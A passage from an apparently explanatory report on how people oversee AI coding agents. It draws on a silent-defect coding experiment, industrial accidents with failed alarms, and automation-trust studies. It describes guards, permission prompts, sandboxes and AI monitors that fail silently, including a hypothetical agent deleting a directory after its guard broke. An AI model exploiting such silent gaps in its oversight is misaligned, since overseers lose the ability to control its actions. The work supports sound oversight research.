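Many participants reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code, but neither check would have revealed the missing refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed them, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, a participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. Between the rounds, the researchers showed all participants how their first three solutions had performed. Afterwards, participants checked about as often as before, but more of them recognised the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of that improvement.

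Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which a silent defect survived. In the first round, they were almost as confident when they had missed the defect (4.12 on average) as when they had fixed it (4.30). Bad results in that round did not make them significantly less confident in the second. One participant explained that when the tests and the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." The ratings measure confidence in the finished code, which isn't quite trust in the checks, but they are the most direct evidence here that people feel fine while a failure is hidden.

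### Whether a visible failure keeps people alert

In their overall comparison, Dissanayake and colleagues did not find that participants looked harder after a visible failure. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. Among the later defects, they fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came straight after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure briefly restores attention and that a single success is enough to undo this, but they call the evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive".

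The difference between the two groups is weaker evidence than the two fractions suggest. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and three more fixes would have put them at 36%, close to everyone else. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, from 1 fix in 12 attempts to 9 in 12, and were not spread evenly over the two groups, though the difference survived a statistical adjustment for this. But if attention had merely faded, the six people should have fallen back to about 39%, the rate for silent defects that came before the visible failure, and they did much worse than that. That baseline is also imperfect, because by the second round everyone had already met a visible failure in the first. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the two subgroups add up to 13 fixes, while 40% of 35 is 14.

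An organisation therefore shouldn't count on a recent scare to keep its operators careful. It would take a much larger experiment to establish how quickly any such effect wears off.

### Why experience with agents did not help

Programming skill was associated with catching silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages mean little, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents was not associated with fixing defects, and people who often delegated long tasks to an agent were no more thorough than people who rarely did.

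A likely reason is that people learn different things from programming and from using agents. To find the refund defect, a participant had to think of refunds as something that could go wrong, make up a test case, and know the correct answer, all of which are ordinary parts of programming. Frequent agent users practice writing requests and accepting results, and they find out about a bad result mainly when something visibly breaks. If a defect goes undiscovered, they learn nothing from it or conclude that the agent did well. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test this explanation, and with 36 participants they could have missed a modest benefit of agent experience. The explanation does fit Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency.

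For guardrails, this suggests choosing reviewers who can read the guard's script and think of a command that would get past it. The team's heaviest user of the agent may not be able to do this.

### Signs that checking has dropped off

Review time is the most promising sign. Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they caught and 5.8 on the ones they missed. Part of the difference must be time spent fixing the code, so a long review doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful. Still, if the same person's reviews get steadily shorter while the changes stay the same size, a team lead should ask why. The reason may be harmless, such as the work becoming more routine.

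On this evidence, asking people how confident they are does not help predict whether they will catch a silent defect, but asking how thoroughly they checked, compared with what is usual for them, may help. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness almost a full point higher on a five-point scale for the defect they caught. Ratings from different people could not be compared in this way because some people simply give themselves higher marks.

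When participants caught a defect, they had spent 62% of the time not typing, against 43% when they missed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. An organisation that tracks clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward the wrong people. Records of what reviewers did are more informative, because a review that consists of rerunning the supplied example, or of asking the agent whether its work is correct, would have missed most of the defects in this experiment. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees also mentioned skimming summaries, approving commands without looking at them, and watching videos while the agent worked.

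Some signs are visible without watching operators, such as a decision log that nobody has opened for weeks or alerts that go to a channel everyone has muted. Asking the team when the guard last blocked something also helps. If nobody knows, they have stopped looking at it. If they name a date, and since then reviews have become shorter and the guard has blocked nothing, someone should test the guard the same day.

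## Checking the prediction against accidents with dead alarms

The evidence so far comes from people using a cockpit simulator, bank customers, and programmers doing short exercises, most of whom had little at stake. Accident investigations show what trained staff did when a real warning system had stopped working. In the four accidents below, the operators' equipment gave no alarm or showed a normal reading while the danger grew.

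| Accident | What gave no usable warning | How long it stayed hidden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Pennsylvania, 28 March 1979 | A light that seemed to show a closed valve | More than two hours | Loss of cooling water and severe damage to the reactor core |
| Cruise ship Royal Majesty, off Massachusetts, 9–10 June 1995 | Satellite navigation, and the alarm that should have caught its errors | About 33½ hours | The ship ran aground 17 nautical miles off course |
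| Blackout in the US and Canada, 14 August 2003 | The alarm software of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company | About an hour and a half | Power cuts in an area with about 50 million people |
| Buncefield fuel depot, England, 11 December 2005 | A tank's level gauge and its separate high-level switch | Gauge: 2½ hours before the tank overflowed. Switch: unknown, at most 17 months | An explosion that injured more than 40 people and a five-day fire |

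The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a slightly different figure for the ship in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Its figure of more than 34 hours seems to count from the ship's departure, but its timeline puts the first loss of satellite data about 52 minutes after departure.

### How the signals got lost

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve opened correctly when pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, but it failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The light worked as designed, so this was a coverage gap and not a broken indicator. Patchwork's audit trail had the same flaw, because it listed actions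 as "denied" after the coding tool had carried them out.

On the Royal Majesty, the cable to the GPS antenna separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind and current. The only signs were a one-second series of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The receiver could also trigger a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

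The ship had another alarm for this purpose, which sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. But the autopilot also used dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed data. Once the receiver had lost its satellites, the two positions therefore agreed however far the ship drifted.

Buncefield had a similar weakness. Tank 912 was filling with petrol when its gauge stuck at 03:05. The gauge system's three alarms for rising fuel all depended on the stuck reading, so none could sound. A separate switch should then have stopped the flow. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, an account by the British regulators of major industrial hazards, staff tested this switch by raising a lever. Lowering the lever disabled the switch, so a padlock was supposed to hold it in the working position between tests. The contractor's staff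 apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. The switch could therefore pass its test and stop working minutes later if the lever dropped.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The rest of the control system mostly kept collecting accurate data, so the operators could have monitored the grid by hand if they had known the alarms had failed. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), nothing in the system alerted them to the failure. When the main server failed at 14:41, the stalled program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

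Both failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff. The staff restarted the main server by 15:08, saw all the expected programs running, and believed they had fixed the problem. They had not told the control room about it, and they did not ask whether alarms were arriving again. So the pages went to people who weren't running the grid and didn't know the alarms were dead.

### Operators who explained the evidence away

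FirstEnergy's operators received much contrary evidence, mostly by telephone. At 14:32, neighbouring American Electric Power (AEP) called about a high-voltage line the two companies shared, which had briefly switched off five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for this. Its operators discussed the call with some concern at 14:51 but did not follow it up. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the site. FirstEnergy's operator replied that the company had no trouble or alarms and so saw no problem.

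This is a clear case of reliance, because the operator took silence as evidence that nothing had happened and used it to reject an accurate report. This reliance also seems to have affected AEP, which decided a minute later to treat the data from its own recording equipment as a "fluke".

Over the next half hour, two power plants reported voltage spikes, and another FirstEnergy control centre asked whether something had happened on the grid. The operators began to accept that something was wrong, but thought it might be "somebody else's problem". At 15:42, one of them told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no indication that this operator told the others at that moment. By then, three of the company's main lines had failed after touching trees. Yet at 15:56, when the organisation that coordinated AEP's part of the grid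 called about an overloaded FirstEnergy line, FirstEnergy still replied that AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

The control room also had paper charts whose pens recorded the load on important lines. While both servers were down, the pens drew flat lines, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

The officers of the Royal Majesty mostly checked the ship's position against data from the same GPS receiver that supplied it. Every hour, as the master required, they plotted the receiver's coordinates on a paper chart, which therefore always matched the electronic map. The bridge also had Loran-C, an independent system that used radio stations on land and showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The second officer regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to check the GPS.

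On the second evening, the chief officer was looking for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. A radar target appeared at about the expected time and place. The chief officer couldn't identify it by eye because of glare from the setting sun, but reported to the master that the ship had passed the buoy. The NTSB thinks the target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The ship was badly off course, but this coincidence made it appear to be on course.

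The second officer took over at 20:00 and never saw the next buoy, but told the master that it had been sighted. The officer later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which should have been too far away to see. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing, and the ship grounded at 22:25.

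At Three Mile Island, the pipe leading from the relief valve was hot, which could have revealed that the valve was open. But the operators were used to high readings there because they believed a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident.

In all three cases, people noticed contrary evidence but found a reason to dismiss it. Each reason was plausible on its own, since radars do miss buoys, neighbouring power companies do have faults and valves do leak. The mistake was to judge each new sign against a display or a silent alarm without asking whether that equipment was working. This fits the prediction that people keep relying on a control while its failure is hidden. It also suggests that more contrary evidence may not be enough to end that reliance, because people can explain away each item separately.

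### Operators who knew and worked around the fault

Buncefield's supervisors could not have been surprised when the gauge on Tank 912 stuck. It had stuck 14 times, about once a week, since 31 August, when the tank returned to use after maintenance. Sometimes the supervisors freed the gauge by "stowing" it, which meant raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. Other times they called in the contractor, who never found the cause. Because the gauge usually started working again, they did not record the faults properly, and the operations manager did not know how often it failed.

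The supervisors' trust in the gauge had clearly fallen. They had brought a small alarm clock into the control room and sometimes used it as a reminder that a tank was nearly full. One of them asked for a second high-level switch because the gauge system was becoming unreliable.

The supervisors still relied on the system. They controlled filling by waiting for its alarms, and sometimes let the fuel rise past the first two alarm levels or even the third. On the night of the accident, the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four other windows on the only screen. The supervisors seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

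This case does not fit the simple idea that people rely on a control less once they trust it less. The supervisors had few other ways to track the fuel. They could not see the flow rates of two of the three pipelines, and they worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes reaching 84 hours in seven days with overtime. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance would suggest that people can distrust a gauge and still rely on it because they have no time to work without it.

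The supervisors also had reason to think a stuck gauge was tolerable, because the separate switch should have stopped the flow before the tank overflowed. They did not know the switch was disabled. According to the Competent Authority, the failure of each device made the site more dependent on the other. Buncefield is therefore a mixed case, in which the known gauge failure became disastrous because the switch had failed silently.

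People at the site had also tolerated running tanks without a working switch. In early April 2004, they knew that the old switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept the tank in use until a new switch arrived on 1 July. Another busy petrol tank had run for at least nine months without one. Several supervisors also did not know that the red emergency stop button on the screen had never been connected.

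### How the patterns mix

The Royal Majesty is mostly a case of operators who did not know about the failure, but its officers had long experience of a related fault. When the GPS signal was poor, the receiver chirped, "SOL" and "DR" appeared, and the map on the radar screen jumped. The crew called this "chopping". It usually set off the loud position alarm and passed within a few minutes. The officers had learned by trial and error to switch the autopilot to a simpler steering mode before acknowledging the alarm, to keep the map usable.

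The officers had learned from chopping to treat "SOL" and "DR" as familiar and usually harmless, and to expect real GPS trouble to come with a loud alarm and a jumping map. Both lessons later misled them. On the last voyage there was no alarm and the map did not jump, so they probably saw no reason to doubt the GPS. The NTSB compares this with a pattern known from aviation, in which crews stop watching the primary indicator and wait for the backup alarm.

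An attempt to fix the nuisance may have contributed to the accident. In February 1995, the cruise line moved the antenna to reduce chopping. Investigators later found the cable running across the bridge roof, where someone could trip over it, but they could not establish why it had come apart.

The ship's depth alarm also gave no useful warning, because the crew had left it at zero, the setting they used in port to stop it from sounding constantly. At sea, they normally set it to sound when there were less than three metres of water under the keel. With that setting, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

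FirstEnergy is harder to classify. Its alarm software had failed before, and the company had decided well before August to replace the whole control system, so in that sense it was tolerating a known weakness, although its staff had not seen this kind of failure before. An operator's log also has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms. If the operator wrote it at the time, someone in the room knew almost immediately, but it may be a later note about the last alarm received. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force could not tell which. The telephone calls are much more consistent with the operators not knowing.

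Three Mile Island is also a mixed case, though to a lesser degree, because the operators did not know that the valve was open but had accepted the high temperature readings. A tolerated minor fault produced the same signs as the dangerous one, as it did on the Royal Majesty.

When nobody knew that a guardrail had failed, an auditor should ask what signal could have reached the operator. When people did know, a better warning would add little, so the auditor should ask why nobody had repaired the guardrail and what everyone assumed would catch the next failure.

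### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators don't write reports about voyages on which an officer noticed "DR" on the screen, checked the cable and arrived on time. So the four accidents show that people can rely on a dead control for hours despite contrary evidence, but not how often they do. The Buncefield evidence is unusual because it includes uneventful cases. The gauge stuck 14 times, and at least 13 of those did not end in an overflow, so stowing it must have looked like a workable solution.

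Nobody measured trust in any of these accidents either. The NTSB writes that the officers "may have believed" that the GPS was so reliable that they didn't need a second source of position. It inferred this from their behaviour, which has other possible explanations. For example, the second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier, and may have claimed to have seen the buoy to avoid looking incompetent in front of the master.

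Testimony after an accident is weak evidence of what anyone was thinking at the time. The chief officer said that at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day, GPS and Loran-C had agreed to within about a mile. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, the difference should already have been about 14 miles. The investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two systems. The chief officer may have misread the instrument, misremembered or been protecting his career.

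Hindsight also makes the clues look clearer than they were, because accounts written afterwards tend to separate the true clues from the misleading ones, which the operators could not do. At about 20:42, a fishing boat near the Royal Majesty radioed a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from where the second officer thought the Royal Majesty was. Readers now know which ship the call was for, but it did not sound urgent and was mixed with conversation in Portuguese, and the NTSB considered it reasonable that the second officer had not responded. In Ohio, a tree-trimming crew saw a real fault but reported it on the wrong line, and the operator could see power flowing normally on the line they named.

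Investigators also have to decide what counts as a cause. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American Electric Reliability Council, an industry body, explicitly ruled out "inanimate events" such as the failure of the alarm processor, and looked for causes in what people and organisations had decided or failed to do. In the Royal Majesty accident, the NTSB included the officers' "overreliance" on automation in its finding of probable cause, along with poor training, design and procedures. Such a finding is partly a judgement about how people should have behaved, so it doesn't show how much they trusted the equipment.

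The accounts of how signals got lost deserve more confidence than those of what people believed, because investigators could test the GPS receiver with its cable disconnected and work out what the lever did to the switch.

### What the investigators wanted designers to change

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island asked for instruments that show the actual position of valves. The equivalent for a coding agent would be a "blocked" message that appears only after the tool confirms that the command did not run.

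After the Royal Majesty ran aground, the NTSB asked the manufacturer of the bridge system to make it compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew when a receiver changed mode or lost accuracy. It asked the GPS manufacturer for an alarm that keeps sounding until someone silences it. It also concluded that critical information should be visible from the console, where the officers did most of their work.

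The investigators traced part of the problem to a misunderstanding between two manufacturers. When the GPS receiver lost its satellites, it marked its data as invalid but kept sending positions. Its designers assumed that other equipment would check for the mark. The autopilot's designers did not program it to do so, because they expected a receiver without satellite data to send blanks or a position that no longer changed. Both assumptions were understandable, and the industry standard did not settle which was right. The NTSB therefore wanted a failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic study of how each part can fail and what follows, to be done during design. If that analysis did not cover every variation in attached equipment, the NTSB wanted another once the details were fixed. The same advice applies when one company's coding tool passes data to another's hook script.

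The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which investigated the blackout, pointed out that an alarm system can be set up to raise an alarm when it fails. Such a check has to test whether alarms reach operators. After the restart at 15:08, all the programs were running, so a check that looked only for running programs would have found nothing wrong. Sending a test alarm through to an operator's screen would have exposed the fault.

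After the Buncefield accident, the Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel in its tanks. The Competent Authority added that overfill protection should be independent of the everyday gauges and not rely on an operator responding to an alarm. It also noted that later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm if the level stayed still while fuel was flowing in. Such an alarm treats an unexpected lack of change as a fault, whereas the operators in these accidents treated it as normal.

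The switch's manufacturer made the simplest change, adding a pin that stops the lever from going below the working position, so a forgotten padlock can no longer disable the switch.

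## Predicting what operators do once they find out

On Tuesday, a colleague asks about a missing directory, and the programmer discovers that the guard has let everything through since Thursday because an update removed jq. Reinstalling jq fixes the guard. This section predicts how the programmer will treat the repaired guard.

Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is relaxing while the control is quiet. Compliance should depend on how often alarms are right (the positive predictive value), and reliance on how often quiet is safe (the negative predictive value). Misses mainly reduce the negative predictive value, so operators who discover one should rely less on the control when it is quiet but respond to its alarms about as readily as before. False alarms mainly reduce the positive predictive value, so they should lower compliance without affecting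 reliance.

The programmer will therefore probably read every command and leave the email for later. If red text appears, they will probably still stop the agent at once, because nothing since Thursday suggests that the guard's blocks are ever wrong. If the guard had instead blocked harmless deletions inside the project folder on those days, the programmer would start to override blocks without reading them, but could still answer email while the screen was blank.

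### Misses against false alarms

Dixon and colleagues tested both halves of this prediction on 32 students, in an experiment reported in 2006 and published as a journal article in 2007. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. The experiment had 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a real gauge failure.

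One group of eight participants worked without help. The other three groups had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. For one group, the aid was perfect. For another, it raised 32 false alarms but never missed a failure. For the last, it missed 32 of the 40 failures but never raised a false alarm.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
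| Agreed with a correct alarm | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Time to respond to a failure the aid had announced | 0.91 s (same kind of trial, no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreed with a correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Went along with the aid's errors | – | – | 35% | 5% |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Tracking error before any failure or alarm | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

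(In their text, Dixon and colleagues give 98 for the group without an aid and 131 for the perfect aid. This contradicts their statement that the perfect aid may have helped, so the table assumes that they swapped the two.)

The results for misses fit the prediction. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid, so they still complied with alarms. But they agreed with the aid less often when it was silent and tracked the ball less accurately, apparently because they were watching the gauge. Watching the gauge helped them catch failures the aid missed, and they accepted only 5% of its misses.

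False alarms did more than predicted. They made students about four times slower to respond to a correct alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also made tracking worse while the aid was silent, even though its silence was always correct. Students with this aid agreed with correct silences about as often as those with a perfect aid, so relying on the aid less changed where they put their attention but not their answers.

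Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms hurt overall performance more than misses. The difference was clear for detection and response time but not statistically significant for tracking, which is unsurprising with only eight people per group.

The experiment only partly matches the programmer's situation. The students knew from the start which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had been right. They were using an aid they knew was bad, whereas the programmer has just found out that a trusted one had stopped working.

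### Why false alarms also reduce reliance

One explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, and come to see the aid as generally error-prone. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this by making both kinds of error equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red or green cue indicated whether to expect the digit, and afterward the students learned whether their answer was correct.

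Reducing the accuracy of the green "no threat" cue from 95% to 75% did not change how strongly people followed the red one. This supports the prediction that misses do not reduce compliance with alarms. But reducing the accuracy of the red cue by the same amount eliminated measurable reliance on the green one, even though the green cue was right 90% of the time in both groups. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so they stop relying on an aid whenever anything about it seems unreliable.

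Other experiments disagree about how separate compliance and reliance are. Rice found that misses also lowered compliance somewhat when people searched aerial photographs for weapons. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, counts *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, by Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, among the studies that found separate effects. The prediction that a discovered miss lowers reliance is better supported than the prediction that false alarms do not affect it.

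After losing a directory, a team may repair the guard by adding broad rules that block anything suspicious. If many of those blocks are wrong, people will take blocks less seriously, and on this evidence they may also stay wary when the guard blocks nothing.

### When misses weigh more

In some experiments, a small number of misses did more damage than a larger number of false alarms. Schuler describes one by Gérard and Manzey, in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant. When the share of correct alarms fell from 90% to 70%, participants acted on alarms without checking about 25% less often. The rate at which they relied on silence without checking fell by about the same amount when the share of safe silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. Gérard and Manzey attributed this to people's wish to avoid errors of omission.

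These percentages can't be applied directly to the deletion guard. At the earlier made-up rate of one hazardous command in a thousand, a command that triggers no warning is safe 99.9% of the time even if the guard has stopped working, so someone who looked only at that figure would barely react to learning of the failure. The programmer reacts because the one hazardous command the guard missed deleted a directory, so any prediction has to account for the stakes.

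Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, ran three experiments with 33 laypeople each. Participants saw sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks, with red highlights marking the people that an AI had supposedly detected. Müller had actually placed the highlights by hand. Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100.

In the second experiment, the average rating was 95.1 for perfect detection, 78.8 for sequences with a false alarm and 65.3 for sequences with a miss. Dixon and colleagues found the opposite order, but they measured performance, while Müller's participants only gave ratings, without having to work with the AI. Müller's participants could also see every error, and several said false alarms were less dangerous than misses.

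The position of the missed person had the largest effect on participants' ratings. They rated the AI 38.3 when it missed someone on the tracks close to the train, and 80.1 when the person was far away and off the tracks. Müller had told participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger, but they still rated it lower when the missed person was in more danger. For people and objects off the tracks, participants rated misses lower than false alarms only when the person or object was close to the train.

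Obvious misses also reduce trust more. In the first experiment, the AI scored 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see and 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight. The duration of the miss had surprisingly little effect. Ratings were lower when it affected three images than when it affected two, but did not fall further when it affected all ten. If operators react the same way, they may lose little more trust in a guard that stopped working for a week than in one that stopped for a day, although the week exposed them to far more risk.

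### The first failure after a good record

A guard's first known failure may come after months without trouble, and there is reason to expect operators to react strongly to it. This reaction is often called the first-failure effect. *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process*, which reports two experiments with a simulated industrial process, found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even when overall performance did not suffer. Schuler summarises work by Manzey and others in which errors affected operators more than good experiences did.

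A silent failure gives the programmer a further reason to react, because it casts doubt on the guard's record. The months before an ordinary miss still count as evidence that the guard usually works, but after a silent failure the programmer has to ask when the guard stopped working, and it may have given no protection since its last block.

The experiments with repeated errors probably understate this reaction, because their participants expected errors or encountered them early. We can't tell from them by how much, and none of them included months of normal use before a first failure.

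### Missed warnings from a privacy detector

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest evidence from AI agents, an experiment with 450 people. An agent took part in a group chat on each person's behalf, with either simulated colleagues or simulated relatives. Participants had listed real information about themselves that they did not want the others to know. A separate AI model checked the agent's messages and showed a reminder when one seemed to reveal something sensitive.

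For 150 of the participants, the agent had access to the sensitive information. The agent revealed some of this information in 377 messages, and the detector missed 61 of them, affecting 56 people. Those 56 rated their trust in the agent 0.58 points lower on a seven-point scale than the 92 people for whom the detector caught every leak (p = 0.012). The researchers excluded the other two participants because they had also received an unnecessary reminder.

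The difference is moderate and in the direction one would expect if misses lower trust, but the analysis was exploratory. Zhang and colleagues did not assign people to experience a miss, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much the agent revealed or how subtly. They also compared six measures, and only trust differed significantly. A standard correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008, which this result does not meet.

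The affected participants also may not have discovered the misses, since they were no more likely than the others to say that the agent had revealed something sensitive. Those who saw every reminder may have felt better protected, which would raise their trust without anyone noticing a missed one. The result is compatible with Meyer's prediction but doesn't test it, because Zhang and colleagues measured trust in the agent, not reliance on the detector. The experiment produced only three unnecessary reminders, too few to compare misses with false alarms.

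### Checking, working by hand and ignoring the aid

An operator who doubts an aid can compare its output with the raw data, which researchers call cross-checking. They can also do the work by hand or ignore the aid. When the aid is a guard that can block an agent's commands, cross-checking means reading each command before it runs. Working by hand could mean deleting files themselves instead of having the agent do it, and ignoring the guard means overriding every block.

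In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eye movements to measure checking. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes to the raw data and away from their other tasks, though the experiment was too small for firm conclusions.

Schuler combined results from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, one of them with an imperfect aid. As the aid improved, people followed it without checking more often and cross-checked it less. They switched from mostly checking to mostly following when about 70% of alarms, or about 60% of silences, were correct. The figures for checking are rough because they come from only three articles for alarms and two for silences. The thresholds are also useless as targets for a guard against rare hazards, because even a failed guard's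 silence is "correct" 99.9% of the time.

Whether people check or ignore an aid depends partly on how easy it is to check. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and others in a simulated control room. When participants could not check alarms and most of the alarms were false, they ignored many of them. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort, but they went back to ignoring alarms when their other task became more demanding. A programmer who isn't too busy is therefore more likely to look properly at a "blocked" message that shows the full command and the path it would have deleted than at one that shows only that a rule was broken.

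People may also approve things without checking them properly, so the programmer who now reads every command may soon click through them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, some participants had to approve every message, while others had to approve only those the detector flagged. In the first group, 62% correctly recognised whether the agent had leaked something, compared with 68% in the second. The difference is small, but it doesn't support the idea that approving everything makes people more careful.

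### Recalibration and overcorrection

Some drop in reliance is useful after operators discover a silent failure. It counts as recalibration if their new behaviour matches how dependable the control now is, and as overcorrection if their extra caution causes greater losses than it prevents.

Schuler's own experiment allows this comparison because checking took time away from a task that earned points. In a simulated drone mission, 125 students each did 100 ten-second trials. In each trial, they could earn up to ten points for tracking a moving target and up to five for reporting threats. An imperfect aid announced whether there was a threat, and to check it, students had to leave the tracking display and look at photographs.

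On average, students who checked lost 3.97 tracking points on that trial. Checking could gain them at most about 2.5 of the five points, because someone who doesn't check but picks the likelier answer is wrong at most half the time. On these numbers, students should never have checked.

But students in the group whose alarms were right 46% of the time checked 85% of alarms in the first quarter of the experiment and still checked 65% in the last. They also checked 81% of silences at first and 66% at the end, although silence was right 87% of the time. This looks like overcorrection that people slowly unlearn, although some early checking was a sensible way to find out how reliable the aid was. Schuler also notes that the theory behind the calculation still needs testing.

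On the made-up figures used earlier, reading every command is worth the programmer's time while the chance that the guard isn't working is above about 14%. Just after the discovery, before anyone has tested the repair, the programmer could easily put the chance that high, so reading every command is good recalibration. If a test then lowers the chance to 1%, a programmer with 500 commands a day would spend about 42 minutes a day reading them to prevent an expected loss of three minutes. Continuing for weeks would be overcorrection, unless the files are worth much more than ten hours of work.

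Operators can also correct too little. A programmer who reinstalls jq and goes back to email without checking that the guard blocks anything is relying on the repair just as they relied on the guard.

### How fast trust and reliance return

Reliance on an aid seems to fall faster than it recovers. Schuler summarises an experiment by Hutchinson and others in which people classified underwater vessels by hand or by accepting an aid's suggestion. The aid's accuracy switched between 95% and 55%. People who started with the good aid used it much less when it got worse, while those who started with the poor aid increased their use only slowly when it improved. In a later experiment by the same group, people tended to use the aid too little at first and adjusted slowly.

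Operators' behaviour can change while their average trust ratings do not. In Schuler's drone experiment, students changed their behaviour mostly in the first 50 trials. When only 18% of alarms were right, they ignored 8% of alarms without checking in the first quarter of the session and 36% in the last. Reliance without checking rose in all five groups. But average trust ratings did not change significantly, possibly because some people's trust rose while others' fell. An organisation that only surveys its staff about trust could miss a large change in how they use a guard.

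None of these experiments measured how many days or weeks people take to recover after discovering that a guard has stopped working. The reliability of Schuler's aids stayed constant, so those results show how people learn about an aid, not how they regain trust in one after it fails. Hutchinson's experiment measured use within a session. A team that wants to predict recovery therefore needs its own records, such as how many commands people open before approving them in the weeks after a failure.

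The programmer may also start relying on the guard again for the wrong reason. As the coding experiment suggested, scrutiny may fade after a single success, and the programmer will see many apparent successes once the guard is back. But a day without incident is no better evidence that the guard works now than it was during the silent failure. The programmer has good reason to relax only after seeing the guard stop a forbidden deletion, which they can test deliberately on the day of the repair.

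## Judging whether distrust spreads to the rest of the system

Suppose the programmer's agent has three controls besides the guard that failed: permission prompts, which require the programmer's approval before the agent does anything risky; a sandbox; and a monitor, a second AI model that watches the agent's actions and raises alerts. All three kept working while the guard wasn't working. Experiments on similar situations suggest that the programmer may trust these controls less after learning of the failure, but that trust in the whole system probably won't collapse.

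### Two kinds of trust and how to tell them apart

People with component-specific trust judge each aid by its own record. People with system-wide trust judge separate aids as one unit, so one bad aid lowers their trust in the good ones. If the programmer's trust is component-specific, they will read every deletion but treat the prompts, the sandbox and the monitor as before. If it is system-wide, they may also start opening the monitor's log when it has raised no alert, or keep sensitive files away from the sandbox.

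Such changes can have other causes, such as a riskier project, so a proper test needs a comparison group. Experimenters give one group a good aid alongside a bad one, and another group only good aids. Distrust has spread if the first group agrees with its good aid less often, checks it more or responds to it more slowly than the second group does, even though that aid has made no mistakes.

System-wide trust can also make people too lenient toward an unreliable aid. Someone who averages two aids with reliabilities of 100% and 75% will treat both as 87.5% reliable, overrating the weaker aid as well as underrating the perfect one.

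### Experiments with two, four and eight gauges

Some early experiments found that distrust did not spread. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes work by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. One of its three automated subsystems occasionally failed, but trust in the other two did not depend on it.

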